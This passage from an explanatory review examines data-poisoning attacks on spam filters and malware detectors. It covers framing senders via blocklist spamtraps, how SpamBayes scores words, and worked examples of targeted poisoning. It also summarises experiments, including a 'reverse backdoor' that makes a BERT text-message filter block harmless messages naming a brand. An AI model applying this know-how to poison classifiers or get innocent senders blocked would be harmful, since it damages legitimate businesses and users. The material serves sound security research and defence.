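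It is hard to say how common these errors are. Spamhaus claims a false-positive rate of 0.02%, according to Gallagher's IBM article *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*. Gallagher notes that outsiders can hardly verify this figure, and does not explain whether it is a percentage of listings or of messages. Spamhaus claims to protect 4.5 billion mailboxes, so even a low error rate could affect many people.

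### Shared servers

Many organisations send email through a hosting company's servers, where hundreds of customers may share the same IP address. If one customer sends spam, or an attacker uses one customer's account to write to a trap, the listing applies to them all. Li and colleagues mention a company whose email suffered because Spamhaus had listed an address it shared with other customers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

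Senders can also share a domain. Gallagher gives the example of newsletters sent through Patreon, a membership platform, from its own domain, where one bad sender can damage delivery for the others. Uceprotect goes further, with lists that cover whole blocks of IP addresses and even entire networks.

Customers of a shared server often can't get a listing removed themselves. S5h accepts removal requests only from the listed IP address, which belongs to the hosting company.

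Legitimate mail from a shared server can be mislabelled as spam in training data even when the server's listing is correct. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, point out that a listed source may send both abusive and legitimate mail, and that even a machine infected with spam-sending malware may send some legitimate messages. An administrator may accept the loss of this mail as "collateral damage" in order to block a bad server, but a filter that labels all the server's mail as spam also learns from the wrong labels.

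### What the list operators replied

Li and colleagues reported the attack to all 14 providers, and five acknowledged it. Spfbl promised to fix the problem. Spamcop and Mailspike confirmed it but said that the cost would make it difficult to defend against. Gbudb and Surbl accepted that the attack could do harm but said it did not affect them significantly. The other nine, including Spamhaus, had not confirmed the problem when the paper appeared.

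None of the 14 appears to have announced a fix since then, though an operator could change how it handles traps without telling anyone. In August 2026, Spamhaus's guide for senders, *Spamtraps*, still listed misspelled domains as a type of trap, but this doesn't show how much weight Spamhaus gives to a message that reaches one. In April 2026, Spamhaus Technology, which supplies Spamhaus's data, advertised a webinar on why legitimate senders end up on blocklists. The notice focused on how systems interpret senders' own behaviour, which doesn't help a sender if someone else has made its server send mail to a trap.

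### What operators could change

Li and colleagues propose changes at each stage of a blocklist's operation:

| Stage | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Catching spammers | Make traps harder to distinguish from ordinary addresses, be careful with misspelled domains, and offer relay servers only to trusted customers |
| Deciding whom to list | Review samples of the mail, combine evidence from several capture servers, check SPF and DKIM, and extend allowlists |
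| Publishing the list | Allow entries for a domain and IP address together, and publish how long and how often an entry has been on the list |
| Removing entries | Let senders leave early, but do not show them the mail that reached the trap |
| Using the list | Consult several sources instead of a single list |

Checking SPF and DKIM would be the simplest defence against forgery, but it would not stop the other two versions of the attack, in which an account holder or a sign-up form causes the victim's own server to send the message. Such a message can pass both checks.

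Reviewing the content has a similar weakness, because a newsletter looks the same whether an attacker subscribed the trap address to it or the sender bought the address from a dealer. Operators want to list the sender only in the second case. Combining evidence from several capture servers would make the attacker do more work, but it might also delay listing real spammers who send little mail.

Blocklist entries that combine a domain with an IP address would help the customers of a hosting company. If one customer misbehaved, the others could keep sending from the same machine under their own domains. Such entries wouldn't help the users of a free mailbox service, who all share one domain.

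Using several blocklists reduces the risk from a single mistake, as long as the lists don't copy from each other. Some do share data, and an attacker could also send mail to several operators' spam traps.

### The operating practices in RFC 6471

RFC 6471 (Lewis and Sergeant) sets out how operators should run a DNSBL. It records the consensus of a research group on spam and is not a binding standard. When someone asked for a statement of best practice in June 2025, Levine (2025), who wrote the technical specification for DNSBLs, answered "Sort of" and pointed to RFC 6471.

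The document lets operators choose any listing criteria, provided that they publish them and stick to them. Operators must also disclose how broad and aggressive their listings are. They should keep a record of why they made each listing, preferably a public one, though they may leave out details that would expose a spamtrap. A wrongly listed sender needs the evidence behind the listing to find out what happened, but Li and colleagues warn that attackers can use the same evidence to locate traps.

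Listings should normally expire. Lewis and Sergeant recommend very short listing periods for automated lists that detect abuse quickly, since such a list will soon catch a spammer who starts again. In their experience, some automated lists become less accurate as the last detection gets older. Training labels taken from the final days of a 30-day listing are therefore particularly doubtful.

Operators should answer removal requests within two days and must answer within seven, unless they have already told the sender that further discussion is pointless. An answer on the seventh day is of little use if the listing expires after seven days anyway. Lewis and Sergeant suggest that many lists can remove entries with "no questions asked" and relist the sender if the abuse resumes. This helps innocent senders, but an attacker can repeat the attack to get them listed again. Many operators respond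 to repeated listings by listing the sender for longer or refusing early removal, and the victim would bear this penalty.

According to Levine, operators don't just believe people who complain, since everyone on a blocklist insists that it is a mistake and many are confused or lying. This makes the real mistakes hard to recognise. Some operators charge for early removal. Uceprotect charges 89 to 449 Swiss francs per IP address, according to Gallagher. RFC 6471 forbids such fees and recommends avoiding lists that charge them.

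The document also notes that some operators have shut down their lists by listing the entire internet, to make users stop querying them. A filter that used such a list to score or label mail would count the listing against every sender. Users can detect this by querying the test address 127.0.0.1, which a working list never includes.

When a detection method goes wrong, RFC 6471 advises blocklist operators to be ready to remove all doubtful entries at once, stop the faulty method and post a notice on their website. This corrects the list but not the filters that trained on it. An administrator could find the affected training messages if the notice gave the entries and dates, but the RFC doesn't call for that much detail.

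## How do wrong labels change what the filter learns?

A wrong label adds a message's words to the wrong counts. The effect on the filter's classifications depends on how common each word is and whether the wrong labels are random or concentrated in one kind of message.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes, the filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked, gives each word a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). Let N<sub>S</sub> and N<sub>H</sub> be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N<sub>S</sub>(w) and N<sub>H</sub>(w) the numbers that contain the word w. The raw score is

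P<sub>S</sub>(w) = N<sub>H</sub>·N<sub>S</sub>(w) / (N<sub>H</sub>·N<sub>S</sub>(w) + N<sub>S</sub>·N<sub>H</sub>(w)).

A word's spam score compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of ham that contains it. A word found in 2% of spam and 2% of ham scores 0.5.

The raw score is unreliable for rare words, because a word that has appeared once, in a spam message, scores 1. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed mixing the raw score with a default value:

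f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P<sub>S</sub>(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score to assume for a word the filter has never seen, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. A word seen only once, in a spam message, then scores 0.75.

### From word scores to a verdict

To judge a new message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool results from several statistical tests. The method multiplies the n scores together, takes −2 times the logarithm of the product, and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The resulting number, H, is close to 0 if the message contains strong evidence of ham.

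A product reacts much more to changes near 0 than to changes near 1. Robinson points out that changing a score from 0.01 to 0.001 cuts the product to a tenth, while changing one from 0.51 to 0.501 hardly matters. H therefore picks up ham words well and spam words badly. To correct this, the filter repeats the calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), which gives a number S that is close to 0 if there is strong evidence of spam. The message's score is

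I = (1 + H − S) / 2.

By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if I is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. A message with strong evidence of both ham and spam scores near 0.5. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" verdict on ham nearly as bad as a false positive, because some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox for the user to sort through.

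According to the same paper, BogoFilter and SpamAssassin's learning component use essentially the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they split messages into words.

### What 100 poisoned messages do

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker then gets 100 more messages into the training data, labelled as spam. Each added message contains the common word "meeting" and the name of an invented supplier, "Hartwell".

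| | Ham containing it | Spam containing it | Raw score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting", before | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "meeting", after | 500 | 150 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| "Hartwell", before | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "Hartwell", after | 5 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

"Meeting" still counts as evidence of ham, though weaker than before. "Hartwell" has gone from a sign of ham to a strong sign of spam.

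The scores of words that the attacker leaves out fall slightly, because the spam class has grown and these words now appear in a smaller share of it. A word in 50 ham and 50 spam messages would drop from 0.5 to 0.495. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted word scores before and after their attacks, with the scores of words in the attack typically rising a lot and the others falling a little.

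To see what this does to a verdict, take a legitimate message with ten scored words, six of them as common as "meeting" and four of them names as rare as "Hartwell". The formulas give these results:

| Poison added to the spam class | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.001 | Ham |
| 100 messages with the six common words | 0.005 | Ham |
| 100 messages with the four names | 0.43 | Unsure |
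| 100 messages with all ten words | 0.71 | Unsure |
| 300 messages with all ten words | 0.97 | Spam |

The names contribute most to getting the message blocked, though the common words also help once the names count as evidence of spam. Real messages have many more words than this example, including words from the header, which Nelson and colleagues assumed the attacker could not control. Any words the attacker misses still count as evidence of ham, so a real message would usually be harder to block.

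### Why rare words are most exposed

A word becomes neutral, with a spam score of 0.5, when it appears in the same share of spam as of ham. The attacker needs 500 poisoned messages to make "meeting" neutral because it appears in 10% of ham, but only about five for "Hartwell", which appears in 0.1%.

Words like this often identify a sender. Company names, surnames, product names and project codes are rare in most people's mail, and an outsider can find many of them on a website. A name that appears in most of the recipient's ham, such as their employer's, is much harder to poison.

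Smoothing doesn't help much against poisoning. It prevents extreme scores when the filter has very little data, but an attacker can supply more data. After 100 poisoned messages, the smoothed and raw scores for "Hartwell" are almost the same.

A sender who has never written to the recipient is in the worst position, because the filter has no ham from that sender to offset the poisoned messages. The spam score of the sender's name starts at the default of 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one poisoned message and reaches 0.95 after ten. This could be a serious problem for a company bidding for its first contract with a customer.

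### Class share and word distribution

The 100 poisoned messages raise the share of spam in the training data from 50% to about 50.5% and change the distribution of words within the spam class. The change in word distribution causes almost all the damage.

An ordinary naive Bayes classifier takes into account the share of training messages in each class, so the extra spam raises every new message's odds of being spam by 2%. By comparison, the poison nearly triples the rate of "meeting" in spam, from 1% to 2.9%, and makes "Hartwell" about 20 times as common in spam as in ham.

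SpamBayes does not use the class share. Robinson's formula assumes that half of all mail is spam, because he wanted the filter to judge a message on its own characteristics and not on how much spam the recipient gets. According to *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019), a change in class share also has a limited effect on the kind of neural network it studied. It alters only one parameter, and in a known way.

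A limit on the ratio of spam to ham, such as the one in Rspamd, is only a partial safeguard. It caps the number of poisoned messages, but a few dozen can be enough to change how the filter scores a rare name while barely affecting the ratio.

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where a filter trains on mail from blocklisted addresses as spam. The paper attributes the damage to naive Bayes using a single word distribution for all spam. That distribution averages the attacker's ordinary business vocabulary with the usual words about drugs and loans, so it describes neither kind of mail very well.

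One kind of attack text drew its words at random from the filter's own model of ham. A second kind did more damage by using only the 8,645 words, out of 19,080, that were more common in ham than in spam. Mixing typical ham into the spam class moves each word's rate in spam towards its rate in ham, but never past it, so the first kind could make "meeting" nearly neutral but could not make it a sign of spam. To do that, the attacker has to use the word more often than legitimate senders do. The second kind does this by leaving out the spam-like words. The word probabilities within a class add up to 1 in this classifier, so the remaining words become more frequent than they are in real ham.

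This also means that adding a word to the attack can weaken it, which is never the case in SpamBayes.

The ratio of spam to ham in the training data matters if the attack is big enough. Miller and colleagues used up to 100,000 attack messages against 8,000 ham messages. A classifier that took its ratio from that data would start with odds of more than 13 to 1 that any new message was spam.

### Wrong labels at random

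Researchers call wrong labels of any origin label noise, and the simplest kinds do surprisingly little harm.

Suppose that a filter mislabels each ham message with probability r, whatever the message contains, and labels all spam correctly. If a certain message has a true probability p of being spam, a learner with plenty of data will estimate it as

p + r(1 − p).

The learner still calls a message spam when its estimate passes 0.5, but that now happens at a lower true probability, namely

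(0.5 − r) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.2, the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The extra false positives are borderline messages, with a true spam probability between 0.375 and 0.5, while obvious ham is still classified as ham. If r reaches 0.5, the cut-off falls to zero and the filter classifies practically everything as spam.

The formula is a special case of a result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. The result covers class-dependent noise, where the filter mislabels ham at one rate and spam at another. If the two rates are equal and below one half, the errors cancel out and the cut-off stays at 0.5. There is no reason to expect equal rates when a filter labels by blocklist.

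Noise of this kind also leaves the ranking of messages intact, since p + r(1 − p) always rises with p. The most spam-like message still gets the highest score, so a better cut-off can in principle undo the harm. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proved a similar result about ranking for a broad class of noise, including some that depends on the content of the message.

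These results describe an ideal learner whose outputs are probabilities. Robinson says that the result of Fisher's method is not a true probability, so the exact cut-offs don't carry over to SpamBayes, but the general point does. If SpamBayes had trained on the same 10,000 messages with 1,000 of the 5,000 ham mislabelled at random, the ten-word message above would score about 0.02 and still count as ham, whereas the attacker turned it into spam with 300 messages.

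### Wrong labels on one kind of message

The reassuring results mostly depend on the errors being spread out. Blocklist errors are clustered, because one wrong listing mislabels every message from a particular server and none from its neighbours. An attacker who writes the messages can concentrate the errors even more.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) compares random, class-dependent and content-dependent noise. With random noise, a classifier stays accurate until the share of wrong labels reaches a tipping point that depends on the number of classes. This point is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, as in a spam filter. With content-dependent noise, accuracy can drop even when only a small share of the labels is wrong.

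In their analysis, the most harmful labelling errors are on examples that clearly belong to one class. They checked the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. Mislabelling a borderline newsletter moves an existing boundary a little, but mislabelling a plain invoice creates a new boundary in the middle of legitimate mail. Most suppliers' mail is clearly legitimate, so falsely listing a supplier causes the more harmful kind of error.

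The effect of wrong labels depends on their share within one kind of message. If the training data contain more copies of Hartwell invoices labelled spam than genuine ones labelled ham, a learner that can recognise such invoices will classify them as spam. With 20 genuine invoices, 21 copies are enough, even in a collection of 10,000 messages.

An attacker who can change existing labels needs only about half as many. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives an example in which the attacker relabels slightly more than half of the examples in chosen regions, and the learner gets those regions entirely wrong. Changing 1% of all labels can then cause an error rate of nearly 2%.

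Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by who decides which examples get wrong labels. In one of the noise models he surveys, examples are picked at random and an adversary then decides whether to flip each one's label. Under the survey's assumptions, this adversary does no more harm than flipping all of those labels would, and a learner with enough data can cope as long as the chance of an example being picked is below 50%. So an attacker's intentions matter less than the ability to choose which messages are mislabelled.

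These changes are hard to detect from overall accuracy. If Hartwell's invoices make up 0.2% of all mail, blocking every one of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, provided other mail is unaffected. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an extreme case in a classifier trained to tell trucks from cars. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars (0.5% of the training data) made it classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

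Trucks were about 3% of that training set, or roughly 290 examples, so 48 is only about a sixth of them, far fewer than the majority argument would suggest. This may be because trucks resemble cars, so the classifier's boundary between them would be weak to begin with. A company's invoices don't resemble spam that closely, so the number can't be used to estimate how many messages an email attacker would need. The paper's main point about accuracy still holds for any classifier. The rarer the targeted class, the less average accuracy falls when the classifier gets that class wrong.

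### Linear and neural classifiers

A linear classifier gives each word one weight and adds the weights up. Naive Bayes works this way, and SpamBayes is similar in that it scores each word separately. The word "invoice" therefore has the same score no matter who sends it. An attacker who wants to poison that score has to outweigh all the ham containing the word, and success would harm every supplier, which makes the attack easier to notice. An attacker who targets a rare name avoids these problems because hardly anyone else uses it.

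Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) also have one weight per word, but training sets all the weights together. As a result, the largest shifts toward spam can be in the weights of words that distinguish the poisoned messages from the rest of the ham. If the poisoned messages are genuine invoices mislabelled as spam, those words are the supplier's name and others particular to its mail.

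A neural network can learn from combinations of words. It might learn that "invoice" and "Hartwell" together mean spam, while treating each word as harmless in general. This lets an attacker disrupt the filtering of one kind of message and leave the rest almost untouched. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes doing this by adding wrongly labelled examples in proportion to the size of the targeted group. The effect on other mail stays small if the group is distinct enough for the model to learn it separately. *Fragile Giants* (2024) adds that groups defined by meaning are harder to poison but closer to what real attackers want. In email, such a group might be all messages about a certain tender, whoever sends them.

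When wrong labels are scattered through the training data, flexible models can lose less accuracy than linear ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels in two collections of small images. On the handwritten digits, logistic regression lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy and the linear SVM somewhat less. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost no more than 0.75 points. The attack was indiscriminate and the data were images, not email, so the result is weak evidence of how a random forest would perform against a few dozen well-chosen messages.

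### When a filter labels its own training data

A filter that trains on its own verdicts can keep reinforcing an error after the attacker has stopped. Suppose the 300 poisoned messages have pushed Hartwell's mail above the spam threshold. When the next genuine invoice arrives, the filter classifies it as spam and adds it to the training data with that label. "Hartwell" now appears in one more message labelled as spam, which strengthens the association the attacker created.

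Correct labels would slowly repair the damage. If the filter learned Hartwell's genuine mail as ham and nothing else changed, the name's score would return to 0.5 after about 295 messages, which would take more than a year at five messages a week. If the filter labels those messages as spam instead, the score never recovers.

The error can also spread to words that the attacker never used. Suppose "valve" appears in 20 ham messages and no spam, and the filter mislabels as spam 50 genuine Hartwell messages that all mention valves. The score for "valve" rises from almost 0 to 0.70, which also raises the spam scores of other companies' messages about valves.

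In a survey, Diochnos discusses learners that train on labels produced by an earlier version of themselves. The earlier version may be biased in some parts of the data, and more than half of its labels there may be wrong. A filter trained on mostly wrong labels learns the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind makes it more confident in that answer. Diochnos raises this as a possibility and gives no measurements for spam.

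SpamAssassin and Rspamd both avoid the direct form of this loop, since neither learns a message as spam based on its own classifier's verdict. A filter that trains only on confident verdicts would also skip the invoice while it was rated "unsure".

Indirect forms are harder to exclude. Rspamd's total score includes the Bayes result, so a poisoned classifier can keep a genuine message's score too high for it to be learned as ham. The filter then misses the correction, though it doesn't learn the error again. Users who never look in the spam folder can't supply the correction. If a company replaces its filter and trains the new one on whatever the old one blocked, Hartwell's invoices enter the new training data as spam, with no blocklist entry left to show why.

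## How much poisoned data did the experiments need?

In the founding experiment on this kind of attack, published in 2008, Nelson and colleagues added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, and SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The result is easy to misread because the attack messages, though only about 1% of the total, contained roughly three times as much text as all the others combined.

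Later experiments needed from five poisoned examples to a large share of the training data. The amount depended mostly on what the attacker was trying to block and how closely the poisoned examples resembled it.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection built around real email from the energy company Enron. It contains 39,399 ham messages and 52,790 spam messages. For the main test, Nelson and colleagues used 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the mail into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The attack messages had empty headers.

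The researchers compared three word lists. The first simulated the ideal attack, which includes every word that could appear in the victim's mail. The second was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The third contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

The ideal attack soon made the filter classify all ham as spam. The Usenet list, which produced the 36% figure, was shorter than the dictionary but did more damage. The two lists shared about 61,000 words, so the difference came from the Usenet list's other words, which included slang and common misspellings. The researchers judged that any of the three attacks would leave most users with no reason to keep the filter once the poison reached 1%. It is unclear whether the 36% includes ham that the filter rated "unsure".

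So few messages were enough because most words appear in fewer than 2% of ham messages. After the attack, every word on the list appears in at least 101 of about 5,100 spam messages, or 2%, so any listed word that is rarer than that in ham becomes a sign of spam. Only the most common words still count in a legitimate message's favour, along with anything the attack left out, such as the contents of the header.

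Nelson and colleagues note that with 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet poison held 6.4 times as many tokens as the clean mail, and the dictionary poison held 7 times as many. Each attack message was therefore more than 300 times as long as an average clean one. They argue that the number of messages is still more visible than the number of tokens, but accept that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

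The length of the attack messages also affects how well the attack works. The average message in the experiments' data had roughly 290 tokens. If an attacker had to keep to that length and spread the Usenet list evenly over many messages, each word would appear in only about 0.3% of them, however many the attacker sent. The attack could then turn only very rare words into signs of spam, so an attacker who can't send enormous messages has to choose the words more carefully.

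### The focused attack

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. Each attack started from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly and put the correct guesses into the attack messages. Those messages also had the header of a real spam message.

When the attacker sent 300 messages and had a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets from ham to "unsure" or spam. The paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so the counts are safer to rely on than the percentage. When the attacker sent only 100 messages but guessed half the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

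With a sample of only twenty targets, a result of 60% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The direction of the effect is more certain, since the attack worked better as the attacker guessed more words.

Knowing the target did not greatly reduce the number of messages an attacker needed. The dictionary attack affected 36% of all ham with 101 messages, while the focused attack needed a similar number to affect 32% of its targets in an inbox half the size. The focused attacker does need less text, since each message can be as short as an ordinary email.

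Both attacks block legitimate mail. A follow-up chapter, *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009), added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

### A third of a million harmless messages

People had argued about poisoning for years before the SpamBayes experiments. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed that opinions seemed to depend on what the speaker sold. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked on Bayesian filters, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

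Graham-Cumming found one published test of an attack meant to raise false positives. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that they used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from about one in six to one in three. Graham-Cumming doesn't report how many messages carried the extra words, so we can learn little from this result about how much poison the attack needs.

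His own experiment used far more messages and did no harm to legitimate mail. He set up a naive Bayes filter that trained itself on every incoming message, using its own classification as the label. He fed it 10,075 messages from his own mail and scattered among them spam whose body was a random string of eight letters. Each had the header of a real spam message, which ensured that the filter would classify it as spam and learn from it.

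Even with 341,700 of these messages, 100 for every real spam message, the false positive rate fell slightly from 0.06%. Random strings never appear in legitimate mail, so associating them with spam does not affect how the filter classifies that mail. The filter did catch less spam, down from 99.80% to just under 97%, because the extra messages made every real spam word rarer within the spam class and therefore weaker evidence of spam.

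The SpamBayes attack used about 3,400 times fewer messages and ruined the filter. The number of wrong or misleading examples is therefore a poor measure of an attack unless one also knows what they contain.

Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". That was reasonable on the evidence he had in 2006, but the focused attack weakens the case for calling it impractical, since a spammer could easily send 100 to 300 ordinary-sized messages.

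### Poisoning through public spam reports

A filter can also take its labels from strangers who claim to have received spam. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, built a text message (SMS) filter that learns this way. Their system searches Twitter and Weibo for posts complaining about spam, extracts the text from the attached screenshots, and stores it as an example of spam. They collected 76,577 messages from 60,941 accounts. An attacker can post a harmless message, call it spam, and wait for the system to collect it.

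The filter uses BERT, a neural language model, which the researchers trained further to separate spam from benign messages. They assumed that the attacker controls perhaps hundreds of social media accounts but does not know who is collecting the reports or how the filter works. The attacker also cannot tamper with the benign training messages.

In the untargeted test, the researchers added random tweets to the training data as spam. The tweets stood in for benign text messages, and the researchers kept only those that the clean filter considered harmless. They then tested the retrained filter on clean data:

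| False reports, as a share of training spam | Benign messages classified as spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.49% | 99.53% |
| 1% | 7.99% | 98.11% |
| 5% | 6.84% | 97.93% |
| 45% | 6.34% | 97.86% |
| 50% | 25.77% | 99.74% |
| 60% | 33.91% | 99.83% |

False positives barely changed until false reports made up half of the spam class. The researchers consider anything above 5% impractical because so many accounts contributed to their collection. In that collection, 5% is about 3,800 messages, or roughly eight posts from each of 500 accounts.

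The amount of poison was larger than these percentages suggest. The published accuracy figures imply about ten spam messages for every benign one in the test data. If the training data had the same mix, 5% of the spam class equalled about half the number of benign messages. This did surprisingly little harm, though that fits the theory that scattered errors are much less damaging than concentrated ones. Real text messages might have given a different result from tweets. The filter also started with a false positive rate of 7.49%, which few email users would tolerate.

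Concentrating the errors on one brand name changed the outcome. In what Li, Zhang and colleagues call a reverse backdoor attack, the attacker wants the filter to block harmless messages that mention the brand. The researchers inserted a name such as "google" at a random position in harmless tweets and added some of these tweets to the training data, labelled as spam. They then tested the filter on 1,000 other tweets containing the same name.

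With false reports at 1% of the spam class, the filter misclassified up to 54.12% of benign messages with the brand name, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.58 percentage points. When false reports exceeded 15%, the filter classified almost all of these messages as spam.

A second version of the attack used real spam with the brand name added. It also had a high success rate at poisoning rates of 5% or less, and it reduced overall accuracy by no more than 2 points even at 30%. This version needs no wrong labels, because every poisoned message really is spam, but the filter still learns to treat the brand name as a sign of spam.

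The test may not predict exactly what would happen to a real company's messages. A bank's genuine messages share more than one word, so if the training data contain many of them with correct labels, the filter might learn to recognise them despite the poison. But an attacker could also copy much more than the bank's name.

### Malware detectors trained on antivirus verdicts

The closest recent parallel to poisoning through a blocklist comes from malware detection. Developers often train malware detectors on files labelled by VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 antivirus engines. They commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it. Anyone can submit a file, and some customers can download the files and verdicts.

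Antivirus engines, like blocklists, assign labels using different evidence from the model that learns from those labels. The engines often match small, specific patterns, while a detector learns from broader features of the whole file. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this mismatch by altering harmless programs so that antivirus engines labelled them malicious, while barely changing the features that detectors use. They also did the reverse with real malware.

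To test the labelling step, the researchers submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal. The alterations raised the average number of engines that flagged them from 0 to 25.90, well above the usual threshold. Altering malware was less successful, since an average of 29.43 engines still flagged it, down from 52.40. The evidence that an attacker can get false labels from VirusTotal is therefore much stronger for harmless programs, which are also more comparable to legitimate email.

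For the training step, the researchers used 241,070 Windows program files and took labels from 13 antivirus engines that they ran themselves. They chose 60 target programs, half harmless and half malicious, all of which the detectors trained on clean data classified correctly. For each target, they added up to 100 near-copies with the wrong label to the training data, retrained eight detectors from scratch, and checked how the detectors classified the original program.

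At 100 copies per target, the detectors misclassified the targets 92.08% of the time on average. The copies for one target made up 0.06% of the training data, which is the relevant figure for an attacker with a single target in mind. Reproducing the whole result would take the copies for all 60 targets, which made up 3.7% of the data.

The 92.08% includes malware that the detectors learned to accept. For the 30 harmless targets, an attack that Yang and colleagues call defamation, the results were as follows:

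| Altered copies per target | Targets called malicious, labels from 13 engines | Targets called malicious, labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.33% | 74.58% |
| 10 | 71.25% | 80.83% |
| 25 | 80.42% | 88.75% |
| 50 | 81.25% | 95.83% |
| 100 | 87.50% | 97.47% |

Five copies were enough more than half the time. The attack was less effective against a combination of 13 engines than against one. The researchers suggest this is because fooling several engines required larger changes to a program, so the copies resembled the original less closely. However, the rule for combining the engines made the attack easier, because a single malicious verdict was enough for a malicious label. A developer who required ten malicious verdicts would be harder to fool, although the altered programs on VirusTotal easily received that many.

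The detectors' error rates varied widely at the smallest number of copies, five per target. With labels from 13 engines, one detector that turns programs into images misclassified 85% of the 60 targets, while another image-based detector misclassified 23.33%. With 100 copies per target, every detector misclassified at least 86% of the targets.

Overall performance hardly changed. Yang and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. Averaged over the eight detectors, F1 fell from 97.43% by at most 0.15 percentage points, in a test with a single target. It fell by 0.06 points in the test with 60 targets and 13 engines.

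### AndroVenom and the effect of a strict threshold

Yang and colleagues describe AndroVenom as the first attack to poison a malware detector through antivirus labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) developed it for Android apps in *Trust Under Siege*. They submitted 160 altered harmless apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one; all 160 were labelled malicious. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the alteration, so the alteration must have caused the false labels.

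The researchers then simulated the training step to avoid filling a public service with false examples. Their target was the TikTok app. They labelled five slightly different versions of it as malware and added them to a training set of about 32,000 apps, so the poisoned examples were 0.015% of the data. For each of five combinations of features and model, they repeated the test ten times with different training data.

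The result depended heavily on the detector's threshold. When the researchers set it to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs against a neural network and in every run against the other four detectors. At a stricter threshold of 0.1%, five poisoned versions never worked against two of the five detectors. One of these two, a linear support vector machine, still classified TikTok correctly after 1,000 poisoned versions.

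The threshold matters for email because operators usually try to keep false positives rare. An attacker may need much more poison against a filter that blocks a message only when it is very confident than against one with a lenient threshold. But the strict threshold protected some models less than others, and the attack still worked against two of them in 80% to 90% of runs.

Lan and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, relabelling random harmless apps as malware. With the detectors set to catch 95% of malware, poisoning 1% of the training data raised the false positive rate from 1.7% to 2.2% for the linear model and from 2.1% to 2.8% for the neural network. With 20% of the data poisoned, the rates were 12.0% and 13.9%. These effects are much milder than the SpamBayes result at 1%, because each SpamBayes attack message contained most of the words in a language, while a mislabelled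 app contains only its own features.

### What the attackers knew, controlled and wanted

The percentages in these papers do not measure the same thing. Nelson and colleagues counted attack messages as a share of all training messages, Li, Zhang and colleagues counted false reports as a share of spam, and Yang and colleagues emphasised the share for each target. The table gives the original units:

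| Experiment | What the attacker knew | What the attacker controlled | Aim | Amount and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, dictionary | The victim's language | Message bodies | Block ham in general | 101 added to 10,000 messages: 36% of ham misclassified |
| Nelson and colleagues, focused | About 30% of the target's words | Message bodies | Block one message | 300 added to 5,000 messages: 60% of targets affected |
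| Li, Zhang and colleagues, untargeted | Nothing about the filter | Public spam reports | Make the filter less accurate | 5% of spam: almost no rise in false positives |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, reverse backdoor | A brand name | Public spam reports | Block messages with that name | 1% of spam: up to 54% misclassified |
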